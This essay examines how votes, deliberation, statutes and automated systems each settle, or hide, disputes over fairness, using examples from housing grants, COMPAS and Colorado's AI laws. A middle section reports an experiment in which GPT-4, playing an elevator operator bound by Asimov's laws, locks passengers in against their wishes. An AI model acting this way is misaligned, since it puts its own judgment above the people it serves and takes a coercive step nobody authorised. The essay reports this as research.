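The usual objection to deciding by vote is that some groups lose every time. An equal vote is worth little to people who can predict that they will lose on the questions that matter most to them. In YouGov's 2026 survey, for example, 72 percent of Black respondents but only 18 percent of White ones supported cash payments to descendants of enslaved people. Black adults make up about 12 percent of the adult population, so even if all of them voted for payments, they would need the votes of about 43 percent of everyone else to win a majority.

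Waldron replied in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that losing a vote is not the same as being oppressed. He distinguished the people who vote on a right from the people whose right is at stake, and was most concerned about majorities that vote to deny a minority a right it claims. He also limited his argument to societies whose citizens mostly take rights seriously, and accepted that widespread prejudice against an isolated minority might justify special protection. These limits make his position more plausible but less useful here, because Americans disagree about whether their country meets the condition. In the YouGov survey, 54 percent of respondents called racism a major problem, but the figure was 82 percent among Democrats and 30 percent among Republicans.

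### Who votes on who counts

Black Americans can at least vote on reparations, but noncitizens generally cannot vote on what the country owes them. A referendum on the cleaner's housing benefit would exclude her. Deciding whether she may vote, either way, already involves deciding part of what the country owes her. Another referendum could not settle whether to include her, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in that one, a difficulty political theorists call the boundary problem.

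In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin examined the common proposal to give a vote to everyone whom a decision affects. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and nobody knows that until after the vote. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Few people would accept this for a housing programme. A narrower principle gives the vote to everyone who must obey the law. This would include the cleaner and exclude people abroad, but it is one of the disputed answers about who is owed equal treatment.

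An electorate can vote to enlarge itself, though this may take a long time. In 1959 about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to let women vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two-thirds agreed to it. The second vote corrected the first, but women could not vote in either, so they had to wait twelve years for men to change their minds.

Pollsters also have to decide whom to include. YouGov interviewed only adult citizens about reparations, and Napolitan interviewed registered voters about admissions. AP-NORC sampled adults, 13 percent of whom were born abroad. The cleaner could have answered AP-NORC's questions but not YouGov's. The pollsters did not choose these samples to settle whether her opinion should count.

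### Whether deliberation narrows the dispute

A poll records what people think before they have heard much from the other side. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to improve on this by choosing ordinary people at random, giving them balanced information and having them discuss an issue for days.

In September 2019, researchers brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. James Fishkin and colleagues compared them with a similar group that stayed at home. Before the event, 79 percent of the participating Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40 percent did. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the questions that had sharply divided them. Because everyone present was a registered voter, the discussions of immigration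 included no one who would have to leave.

Discussion can also drive people apart. In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had small groups in two Colorado cities discuss affirmative action, climate change and same-sex civil unions. The groups in liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. These groups were mostly like-minded and had no trained moderators or balanced briefings. The contrast with Texas suggests that the mix of people in a group matters more than whether they talk, although the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

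Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to prepare changes to its constitution. In 2017, 64 percent of an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens favoured allowing abortion for any reason, and the following year 66 percent of voters voted to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly made the issue easier for politicians to handle, but a third of voters still disagreed. A later assembly recommended replacing a clause about women's duties in the home. The government changed the proposed wording, and 74 percent of voters rejected the government's version in March 2024.

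Deliberation may help even when it does not produce agreement. In a 2013 study of a series of deliberative polls, List, Fishkin and two colleagues found that more participants ranked the options as if they lay along the same line after deliberating. People who rank options this way are less likely to produce the circular majorities that troubled Arrow, even if they still disagree. The effect was larger for issues that had received little public attention, so it would probably be weaker for affirmative action, which Americans have argued about since the 1960s.

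## What an automated system must decide that a law can leave open

Suppose a city council cannot agree on who most deserves help with rent. It votes to award 500 grants a year "fairly, to households at risk of losing their homes" and leaves the details to the housing office. Caseworkers read the applications, and each applies a slightly different idea of fairness. A few years later the office buys an automated decision system to choose among 2,000 applicants. A conventional program cannot run on the council's sentence, so the people who build it must answer six questions that the council left open:

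1. Whom does the system cover?
2. What outcome does it predict or reward?
3. Which facts about people may it use?
4. Where is the cutoff?
5. Which mistakes matter more?
6. Who may override it?

### How each choice fixes part of a version of equality

"Household" could cover a family without legal status, three students who share a flat, or a man who sleeps in his brother's spare room. A caseworker can decide about each applicant individually without stating a general rule, but the builder of an automated system must define a household before the first application arrives. If the online form requires a tenancy agreement, it excludes the man in the spare room, even if nobody at the housing office discussed people like him. The definition determines who gets equal treatment, which was also the issue in the disputes over noncitizens' benefits.

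The builder also needs to predict an outcome that appears in records. Courts keep records of eviction cases, so a builder might train the system to predict those. It would then give high scores to tenants whose landlords go to court and low scores to tenants whose landlords change the locks instead. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found an error of this kind in software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

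Even with perfect records, the builder would have to choose whether to rank families by need or by how much a grant would help. A family that owes $9,000 in rent is in more danger of eviction than one that owes $900, but a $1,000 grant will probably save only the second family's home. Ranking by predicted risk puts the first family higher, while ranking by predicted benefit puts the second higher. The council's phrase "at risk" suggests ranking by risk, but members who wanted to keep as many people housed as possible may have meant ranking by benefit.

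The law limits which facts a system may use, and the limits differ between countries. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) sets out what British law requires of people who build predictive models. American law has led many computer scientists to recommend deleting protected traits from the data. In Britain, deleting them is no defence if another input corresponds exactly to the trait, and the builder's motives do not matter. In a 1990 case, a local council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free, and the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination. But Sargeant and Magnusson think a British lender could lawfully turn people down for owning an Android phone, even though the phone may be a sign of low income,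 because poverty is not a protected trait.

Sometimes the law forbids an input even though it makes predictions more accurate. Until 2012, European insurers could charge men and women different premiums because sex helps to predict claims, but the European Court of Justice ended the practice. The principle "treat like cases alike" does not specify which cases are alike. Whoever chooses the inputs decides this, because a system will give the same score to any two people whose data are the same. The inputs also set the date from which the system measures equality. If the housing system ignores everything before last year, it will treat a family whose landlord illegally evicted it in 2015 like any other family.

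The budget sets the cutoff for the rent grants, since the money runs out after the 500th. The builder must still decide whether to rank the whole city together or each district separately. If there is no fixed number of grants, the right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to help a household that then loses its home is four times as bad as paying one that would have managed anyway. If *p* is the chance that a household will lose its home, the office should pay when

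4 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above 0.2. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5.

Many programming tools use a cutoff of 0.5 unless the builder changes it. A builder who never looks at that setting has in effect decided that helping a household that would have kept its home is as bad as failing to help one that loses it. A household with a 30 percent chance of losing its home will then get nothing. Red-light cameras also need a number. A police officer can be lenient without naming one, but a camera needs an exact grace period, and leaving it at zero is also a choice. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that the grace period is often 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

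The builder must also decide whether a caseworker may overrule the system. If nobody can, a household whose main earner has just died keeps its old score. Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these stages should keep human judgement, and even some inefficiency, in another. For example, a camera might record cars while an officer decides which drivers to fine. They accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce officials' bias. Overrides give up some of this advantage. If caseworkers make exceptions mainly for applicants who argue well, two households in the same position will get different results. Overrides are also of little use when staff cannot see what produced a score, as with the Dutch benefits model.

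### Why software reduces the benefits of ambiguity

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why lawmakers and programmers find it hard to work together on such systems. Programmers usually start from a specification, a detailed statement of what a program should do in every situation, and they call any departure from it a bug. Lawmakers often leave out the details on purpose, as Congress did in 1991, and let courts fill the gaps later. Their reasons include political deadlock and doubt about which situations will arise or how best to solve a known problem. Kroll and colleagues therefore tell computer scientists not to expect a complete and consistent theory of fairness from lawmakers. They add that lawmakers would probably not accept such a theory from computer scientists either.

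When a program applies an ambiguous law, the developer takes over part of the work of filling the gaps from judges and agencies. Kroll and colleagues give three reasons to avoid this. The developer's reading applies to everyone the program covers, voters have no practical way to hold the developer responsible, and the developer probably knows little about the policy. The program also keeps the same interpretation for as long as it remains in use, whereas a colleague may correct a caseworker who misunderstands the council's sentence.

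Their main advice to lawmakers is to consider being more specific when software will apply the law. They also suggest ways to keep some of the benefits of ambiguity:

- Where politicians are deadlocked, an agency can publish guidance for developers and agree with them on properties that the program must have.
- Where circumstances may change, the law can set an expiry date for the software, so that officials have to review it. The article concedes that such dates do not always lead to real reconsideration.
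- Where nobody knows which policy works best, the government can run several programs side by side.
- A law can place narrow, checkable rules inside a broad standard, and require a statement of the program's purpose.

This advice works better for some causes of ambiguity than for others. An expiry date helps a council that does not know what next year's housing market will be like. But a council that used the word "fairly" because its members disagreed cannot just be more specific, since they could not agree on a specific text. Guidance from the housing office would still be better than leaving the matter to a software company, because residents could read it and complain to officials they know. But it would not have the support of the council members whose version the office rejected.

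The article also describes technical tools for what it calls procedural regularity, meaning that officials apply the same announced rules to everyone. One is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before using a program, the office publishes a short string of characters computed from it. If the office later shows the program to a judge, the judge can recompute the string and confirm that nobody has altered the program since. This would stop the office from quietly changing the rules to favor a friend of the mayor. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment does not show that the rules were good.

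Kroll and colleagues also thought American law favoured making the choice early, and in 2017 they called building nondiscrimination into the original design the safest path. In *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's firefighters, the Supreme Court had let employers consider fairness to all races while designing a test, but limited their freedom to discard the results afterwards. Building nondiscrimination into the design has since become less safe for organisations that receive federal money, because the Justice Department issued guidance in 2025 against neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect.

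### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a numerical speed limit leaves a programmer to decide when to issue a ticket. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue tickets for breaking the limit. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

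The programmers had exact speeds and limits and agreed on what "65 miles per hour" means, but they still had to decide what counts as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver does 67 in a 65 zone for ten minutes, a program could issue 600 tickets, one ticket for the whole stretch, or none with a tolerance of five miles per hour. Legislators had never needed to choose, because a police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. The car in the experiment also went over the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly at the limit, which is a good reason to allow some tolerance but doesn't establish how much.

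The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Students who followed the letter of the law often found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them.

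The experiment shows that someone with authority can leave programmers fewer choices by making more of the decisions in advance. The students had no legal training, and professional developers might have produced more similar programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the students said they would not want to drive under the programs they had written, though one said she would if she could build in a back door for herself. The researchers warned governments against letting outside contractors code the law, because details that look minor can greatly change the result.

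Later work has dealt with more complicated statutes. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Nel Escher and colleagues had fifteen teams turn part of American bankruptcy law into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh. This happened even on teams with legal experts, because they and the computer scientists misunderstood each other.

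Lawyers can also miss mistakes in finished code. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for writing statutes as code. Its developers showed French lawyers a piece of American tax law in this language and asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Seven said yes, but only two of them spotted a bug the developers had planted. The developers found this encouraging, since the lawyers had taken only a two-hour course and did not know American tax law. But a government that relied on the other five would have applied the law incorrectly.

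Some statutes contain numbers and still give wrong results when a machine applies them. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects examples from European traffic rules and finds that drafting them as code would not have exposed every fault. Suppose a rule counts any minute in which a truck moves as a minute of driving. A driver who creeps forward once a minute in an hour-long queue would be counted as driving for the full hour, even if the truck moved for perhaps five minutes in total. Code that followed this rule exactly would still overcount the driving time, because the fault is in the rule itself.

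A more radical proposal is to make the algorithm itself the law, so that there is no separate text to misinterpret. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) warns that this would make the law more rigid and that few people could read it. Someone who thought a decision unjust could no longer argue that officials had misapplied the law, and would have to challenge the law itself. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) similarly concludes that a rule in code needs proper approval at the design stage because there is little room to reinterpret it later. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would limit coding mainly to prescriptive rules and keep a human decision-maker where a provision calls for judgement. That is sensible for a filing deadline or a tax rate, but it leaves caseworkers to decide what "fairly" means.

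### When equal error rates are impossible

A council might try to settle the matter by requiring the system to make equally few mistakes about each group. This requirement is still ambiguous, because there are several ways to count mistakes, and they can conflict.

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime if released. The software assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and we later learn who reoffended. These people are the "true cases" in the table.

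| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flagged people who are true cases) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Share of true cases caught | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate (share of other people flagged) | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the software flags the same share of people who would have reoffended in each. But a person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

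The American statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the share of a group who are true cases, then

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of true cases caught.

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If *p* differs between groups but precision and the share caught are the same, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the system never raises a false alarm or catches no true cases. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give each person a probability instead of a flag.

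Both papers followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5 percent of white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, as Chouldechova's identity shows.

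A court can make the false-alarm rates equal, but only by accepting less precision in group B or more missed cases in group A. If the software flags 160 innocent people in group B instead of 40, both groups have a 20 percent false-alarm rate, but only half of the flags in group B are correct. The court could instead cut the false alarms in group A to 25 people, or 5 percent. To keep precision at 80 percent, the software could then flag only 100 true cases in that group and would miss the other 400.

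The result applies to human judges as much as to software, because it depends only on counting. It does not show which rate should be equal. Someone who thinks equality means that evidence should count the same for everyone will care about precision, and someone who thinks innocent people should run the same risk of losing their liberty will care about false alarms. The choice also depends on the consequences of each mistake. In the court, a false alarm may put an innocent person in jail, while in the housing office it gives $1,000 to a family that would have managed without it. For the housing office, it is worse to miss a family that then loses its home, so the council has more reason to equalise the share of true cases caught.

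The identity also does not show that the figures for true cases are correct. Courts know only whom the police arrested again, not who reoffended. If officers watch group A more closely, some of the difference between 500 and 200 comes from policing, and a system with equal measured precision for both groups may actually be less reliable for group A. Better evidence can reduce every kind of mistake, but some conflict will remain as long as prediction is imperfect and the groups differ.

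Another approach, statistical parity, requires the system to flag each group at the same rate. The software in the example fails this test because it flags 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Conditional statistical parity, which Sargeant and Magnusson also describe, compares only people who are alike in "legitimate" features. The software might pass if the number of past convictions counts as legitimate and fail if it does not. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that the law does not treat every statistical gap as discrimination, and that a model can discriminate unlawfully in ways these measures do not detect.

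### Language models that apply written principles

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can follow instructions in ordinary words. Companies train them partly on written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification. In Anthropic's original method, a copy of the model criticises an answer using a randomly chosen principle, the model revises the answer, and the company trains the model on the revisions. The housing office could therefore give a language model the council's own sentence and ask it to choose among the applicants, without anyone first defining fairness.

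*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, play an elevator operator bound by these laws. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors, a couple insisted on going down to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator. When the researchers said that some time had passed, GPT-4 applied the same laws and let the couple out, because holding them longer might do more harm than good.

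The researchers then measured how often models disagree when applying the same rule. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five models to judge whether chatbots' answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

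That figure counts a case as disagreement even if only one of the five models differs from the others. The conversations were a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, and the answer does not mention equality. One model may mark the answer as breaking the rule, while another marks the rule as not applicable. So some of the disagreement was probably about when the rule applies, not about what equality requires. That is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the rule, but adding a sentence about its scope might fix it.

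He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the models how to read. They used twelve strategies adapted from legal interpretation, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to its purpose. To measure disagreement they used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of models that give the answer *y*. It is zero when all five agree. If the answers are yes and no and the logarithm has base 2, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. For each of the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instructions about how to read. Some rules improved under many strategies and others under only a few.

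The other remedy was to rewrite a rule repeatedly until simulated interpreters agreed more about it, much as an agency might clarify a statute. This also made judgments more consistent, but agreement among models does not show that the new wording expresses what anyone wanted. If the procedure replaced "treat applicants fairly" with "never consider an applicant's race", models would probably agree more, but only because the new rule adopts anticlassification. The procedure rewards agreement and penalises wording that is undesirable in other ways, such as being too long. Without a further check, it can settle a political dispute in one side's favour merely because that side's version is easier to apply.

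In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests to find situations in which principles conflict. Each request set two values against each other, such as business success and social equity. They collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In more than 70,000 cases, the answers differed widely across most of the models.

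These twelve models came from companies with different principles, so their disagreements do not show how differently they would read a single text. Another part of the study tested this by having three models read OpenAI's specification and judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's own models complied with it. One found problems in 48 percent of the answers, and the others in 36 and 37 percent. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the answers. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the principles rather than carelessness.

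Some requests seemed to have no answer that satisfied the specification. All five of OpenAI's models failed the check in 0.7 percent of cases where they disagreed least and 9.7 percent of cases where they disagreed most. One request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One answer stressed fairness to poorer customers, and another left prices to the market. The specification required an objective point of view, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that a truly neutral position exists on such questions.

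The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Companies have since released newer models, which may agree more often. Even if they do, the version of a value they agree on may not be the right one, since similar training data may have given them the same leaning.

### Whether interpretation restores flexibility or hides the choice

A language model could restore some of the flexibility that ordinary code lacks. It could read a letter from a man staying in his brother's spare room and recognise that he is at risk of homelessness, even though the form has no box for his situation. In such cases people mostly agree on the rule's purpose, and the only difficulty is that nobody foresaw the facts.

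When people disagree about a rule's purpose, the model has to rely on something the council did not supply. In a study by He and colleagues, all five models tended towards broad readings, but the strength of the tendency varied and some rules produced narrow readings. Two cities could therefore enact the same sentence, buy different models and end up with different versions of fairness. Installing an update could also change a city's version without a vote or an announcement, and the 2,000 applicants would have no way to know.

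Human caseworkers also disagree, and some are prejudiced, so inconsistency alone is not a reason to prefer them. A single model may well be more consistent than twenty caseworkers, but it applies one reading of fairness to everyone, which is the danger Kroll and colleagues saw in leaving the details to a programmer. An applicant who loses under that reading will probably lose every time, whereas someone rejected by one caseworker might succeed with another.

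Vague laws become clearer because courts give reasons, people appeal and later judges follow earlier rulings. He and colleagues point out that the usual methods of training models on principles have no comparable safeguards, and no record of why the drafters chose particular words. A model can write reasons for each decision for an appeal officer to examine, but those reasons may not describe what produced the decision. Even an accurate explanation does little to help an applicant if nobody at the housing office can change how the model applies "fairly".

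Without such a power, the council's vague sentence hides the choice more thoroughly than a points formula would. Residents can read a formula and object that it gives too little weight to children or too much to debt, but a prompt such as "choose fairly" gives them nothing specific to object to. The housing office could reveal part of the choice by running the old and new models on the same 200 past applications before each update and publishing the decisions that changed. If the new model refused grants to most of the families with large debts, the council would have to discuss whether it had meant that.

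## Ways to write a rule while the dispute continues

The council still has to award 500 grants this winter, even if its members don't agree on what "fairly" means. It can write one version of fairness into the rule, for example by ranking households by their risk of eviction, or tell an agency or the courts to choose. It can use software to decide the easy applications and send the disputed ones to a caseworker. It can let the housing office use any system it likes, as long as it tells applicants about the system. Or it can adopt one version for three years and then vote again.

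| Option | Who decides | What stays open | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a version and say so | The legislature | Whether to amend or repeal it | People who do worse under that version | Opponents defeat it before anyone learns how it works |
| Delegate to an agency or court | Officials or judges | The content, until they rule | People affected before the ruling | The answer changes with the officeholders |
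| Leave disputed cases to a person | Individual reviewers | Each new case | Applicants who get a hurried or hostile reviewer | Reviewers disagree, or approve whatever the software recommends |
| Require disclosure only | Whoever builds or buys the system | Which version the law prefers | Rejected applicants, who must find the error themselves | The builder's version stays in force and few people notice |
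| Adopt a version for a fixed term | The legislature, twice | What happens after the term | People affected during the term | Legislators renew it without a review, or let it lapse by accident |

Most laws combine several of these. Colorado has tried nearly all of them since 2024, in two successive laws on automated decisions.

### Colorado chooses a version

In May 2024 Colorado passed what Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. Senate Bill 24-205 applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and school admissions. It required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The statute defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or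 group" because of a protected trait, as quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the law.

Colorado chose a version of equality that covers results as well as intentions when it included the words "or impact" in its definition. Suppose the city in the apprenticeship example had used software to rank applicants by exam score and hired few people from group B. It could not have met its duty just by showing that nobody meant to exclude group B. But the word "unlawful" left part of the choice open. The definition did not specify how large a disparity had to be to count as unlawful or what would justify one, so companies had to look to other anti-discrimination laws, where both questions were already in dispute.

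The statute also exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This reads most naturally as a rule about recruitment. The city could have used software to find people in neglected districts and invite them to apply, but the exemption would not clearly have covered giving them extra points in the final ranking. xAI read it much more broadly, as permission to favour some groups in the decisions themselves.

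Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations, noting that anti-discrimination laws generally forbid intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they wanted to revise it. Supporters valued the steps it required companies to take before anyone got hurt. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group in Washington, lists the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments among the law's important protections. In August 2025 the legislature met in special session to fix the law, failed to agree on how, and postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

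### The lawsuit and the federal government

President Trump singled out the Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, saying it forced AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted at the end of April that the list had not yet appeared.

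On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court. xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok tells people, that Colorado was regulating business in other states, and that the law was too vague to obey. The law lets companies redress "historical discrimination", and xAI asked how far back they must go and whether the Irish and Italian immigrants of the 19th century count. Colorado's legislators had not specified which wrongs a company may redress, a question that anyone writing a reparations rule also has to answer.

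This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it is less damaging than xAI suggested. The exemption was optional, so a company unsure of its limits could choose not to rely on it. The vagueness of "unlawful impact" was more serious, because every company covered by the law had to guess what the term meant.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to Cooper and colleagues, it made two arguments under the Equal Protection Clause. The first was that the law compelled discrimination, because results for different groups almost never match exactly and companies that feared liability would adjust their systems until the results matched. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The second argument was that the exemption authorised discrimination by letting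 companies sort people by race as long as they did it for diversity.

The Office of Legal Counsel made the first argument about employers six weeks later, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Companies do have an incentive to watch the totals. But the duty covered only unlawful disparities, so a lender with a sound business reason for its criteria could have kept them. The department also claimed that Colorado put demographic traits ahead of "accurate and merit-based outputs", as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. That claim assumes the outputs measure merit. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness may have been accurate about costs and still wrong about who needed care.

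In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

Colorado never had to answer these claims because a magistrate judge suspended the case on 27 April at the parties' request. The judge also told Weiser not to enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules.

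### The 2026 replacement

A state working group had published a much narrower framework in March. Lawmakers introduced a similar bill on 1 May, and the Senate passed it on 7 May, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, and Polis signed it the same month, so the 2024 law never took effect. After two years of argument, nobody had evidence of whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination, pushed companies into quotas or done neither.

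The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the exemption for diversity. From 1 January 2027 it gives people these rights instead:

- A company must tell people, before it uses the technology, that an automated system will materially influence a decision about them. A prominent public notice is enough.
- If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe it in plain language and explain what part the system played.
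- The person can then correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- The person can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act leaves existing law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, to govern discrimination, and adds that using software is no defence. It divides fault between the developer and the company that used the system, and voids contracts that would shift either party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. The courts will therefore again decide, case by case, which version of equality to apply.

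Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* presents correction and human review as the gains for consumers. EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems and that individuals cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 to do so in the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. A tenant wrongly rejected by a faulty system will therefore usually bear the loss herself.

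The replacement removed the duty at the centre of the lawsuit, which made many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review. The case remains open, but by mid-November the docket showed no activity since April apart from a lawyer's withdrawal. Federal criticism of the old Colorado law also continued after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal still named the law.

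If Weiser adopts his rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to ask for an injunction, and the judge will then need time to rule. The new law will take effect on 1 January, but the order bars enforcement for anything that happens before that ruling or in the two weeks after it. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the ban to xAI.

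### What the attorney general still has to decide

The new law applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision, and it lets the attorney general define that phrase. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records that his office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The office must adopt final rules by 1 January.

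Under the October draft, officials would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this treats agreement as influence. He has a point. Suppose a letting agent, working alone, would reach the same result as the software on 85 of 100 applications. If she reads its scores after making up her mind, officials would still presume that the software influenced all 85 decisions. But the rejected applicants cannot know what she would have done without it, and only her employer has records that might show this. The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the employer, which can use those records to rebut the presumption.

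Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply a fixed cutoff, because they exercise no discretion of their own. That would exempt many of the systems whose builders have made the choice most completely. A tool that rejects every tenant with a credit score below 620 has no discretion because whoever picked that number had already decided which tenants to reject.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology firms, banks and others asked at the hearing for more time and for changes to the rules. Consumer groups complained that the rules were too lenient, and a lawyer for EPIC testified that many of the drafts would let companies go on avoiding responsibility for harm. The dispute over what equality requires has become a dispute over what counts as influence, which one official has to settle by the end of the year.

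### Whether disclosure leaves a hidden version in place

A disclosure rule appeals to legislators who disagree because none of them has to give up their version of equality. But the system still applies one version, and if legislators don't choose it, the company does, perhaps by accepting a default setting.

Colorado's notices will do little to reveal that choice. If a screening tool rejects 40 percent of tenants in one group and 20 percent in another, each rejected tenant receives an accurate account of her own case, but none of them can see the pattern. The impact assessments in the 2024 law would at least have required companies to look for such a pattern.

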